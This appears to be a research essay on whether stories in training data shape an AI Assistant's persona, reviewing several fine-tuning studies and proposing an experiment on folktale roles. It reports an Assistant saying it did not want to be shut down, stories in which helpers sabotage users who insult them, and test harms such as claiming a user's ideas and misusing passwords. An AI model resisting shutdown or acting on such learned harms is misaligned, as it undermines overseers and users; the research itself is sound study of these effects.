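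The model might treat people from famous universities as trustworthy. That could explain the moral views, but not the habit of comparing things to otters. Perhaps the Assistant resembles graduates of these universities because it is an expert on many subjects. A mug from Yale has no function in the plot, so the folktale catalogues give no reason to expect this result.

### What this means for persona selection

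Cocola and colleagues think their results complicate the persona selection model. On that view, training changes the Assistant by providing evidence about who the Assistant is. A story about two people in an office, written at a user's request, provides very little evidence of that kind. The pretraining text also probably has no character who responds to "don't make any edits" with facts about bees, so training probably didn't select an existing character.

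They propose that the model matches internal states instead. Let $L_T$ be the model's state just after a trigger $T$, such as an insult. If behaviour $B$ followed that state in the stories, it becomes more likely in a chat to the extent that the two states are similar:

$$\text{similarity}\big(L_T(\text{story}),\ L_T(\text{chat})\big)$$

A defender of persona selection could reply that the affinity effect makes sense only if the model represents the Assistant as similar to certain people, which is a large part of the theory. Marks and colleagues also allow that training can teach the Assistant behaviors no earlier character showed. The new results seem to me a much bigger problem for the theory's account of how training works than for its account of where the Assistant comes from.

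Matching states would allow plot to matter, because the state after an insult presumably reflects earlier events as well as the speaker's character. Cocola and colleagues cite a suggestive case from a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and others, who estimated which training documents had most influenced particular outputs. When the Assistant said that it didn't want to be shut down, one of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in a desert. The Assistant and this person face a similar predicament but probably don't have similar personalities. However, a single document is very weak evidence that plot matters.

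### What the experiments varied

| Study | What changed in the training text | What this can test |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Whether AI characters choose well or badly | Behaviour |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Whether there are stories about an admirable AI | Traits and behaviour together |
| Minder and colleagues | Whether and when a decent speaker comments on a page | Values and timing |
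| Cocola and colleagues, insults | How many helpers sabotage someone who insults them | Behaviour |
| Cocola and colleagues, body language | How a helper seems to feel about a task | Traits |
| Cocola and colleagues, paired characters | Which kind of character has a habit | Resemblance |

None of these studies changes a character's role in a plot while keeping the character's traits the same. The imprinting stories couldn't be used for this as they stand, because their authors describe them as lacking a clear plot. An insult followed by bad advice is a sequence of two events, not a full tale. The experiments support the general claim that stories can change the Assistant, but they don't test the fourth premise, about story roles.

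### An experiment on story roles

The missing experiment would need the same helpful character in several roles. Suppose a patient, polite bookkeeper shows a shopkeeper how to check her accounts, and she finds the mistake that saves her shop. Researchers could have a model write 2,000 variations on this opening, with different names, trades and problems, and give each one three endings:

- **Helper:** the bookkeeper congratulates her, and she uses the accounts to get a loan.
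- **False hero:** he tells the bank that he found the mistake himself, and she exposes him.
- **Disguised villain:** he was helping her only to learn where she keeps her money, and he steals it.

The researchers would fine-tune three copies of a model, each on all 2,000 openings with one kind of ending. The numbers need to be equal because false heroes are much rarer than villains in real tales, so a difference between the two could simply reflect how often each appears. The method with bees and crows wouldn't work here because the three bookkeepers behave identically until the last scene, so the model couldn't tell them apart when the trigger came.

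A harder problem is that stealing money reveals a trait, so readers of the complete stories will think the thief less honest than the helper, however polite both were at first. A fourth copy could help. Its stories would contain the disguised villain's acts in reverse order, so that the bookkeeper steals the money, repents and then helps. Readers would rate the bookkeeper in each complete story, and the researchers would keep only pairs in which the thief and the repentant thief had similar ratings. Many pairs would fail this test because people tend to forgive those who repent.

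The test would be a long conversation in which the Assistant helps a user with a project. Both early and late, it would have chances to claim the user's idea in a message to the user's manager and to misuse a password. The researchers would publish forecasts like these before training anything:

| Stories used | Trait similarity | Folktale roles | Post-training holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | No harm | No harm | No harm |
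| False hero | Claims ideas and misuses passwords, early or late | Claims ideas, mostly late | No harm |
| Disguised villain | Same two harms, early or late | Misuses passwords, mostly late | No harm |
| Thief who repents | About the same as disguised villain | Harm early or not at all | No harm |

"Mostly late" needs a number too. The forecasters might predict that at least 60% of the harm will come in the last quarter of the conversation, compared with 25% if it were spread evenly.

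Late harm alone would show that the model had learned an order of events, and so that plot matters, but it would not specifically support Propp's categories. The false hero tests those categories better because Propp distinguishes him from the villain by his actions, while trait similarity suggests that one kind of dishonesty should spread to others, as it did after training on insecure code.

With 720 conversations for each copy, the number that Cocola and colleagues used for each trained model and kind of user, a harm rate of 10% would have a 95% margin of error of

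$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{720}} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two copies would be about 3 points. This assumes that the conversations are independent, and fine-tuning the same model twice can give somewhat different results, so the researchers should train several copies on each kind of story.

Even a clear success would show only that plots can shape a persona when a model trains on thousands of similar plots. In a base model, the affinity effect was much weaker when Cocola and colleagues mixed their stories with pretraining-like text. To find out whether plots matter at their natural frequency, researchers would have to vary the plots during pretraining. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train, so four versions of that size would cost about $140,000.
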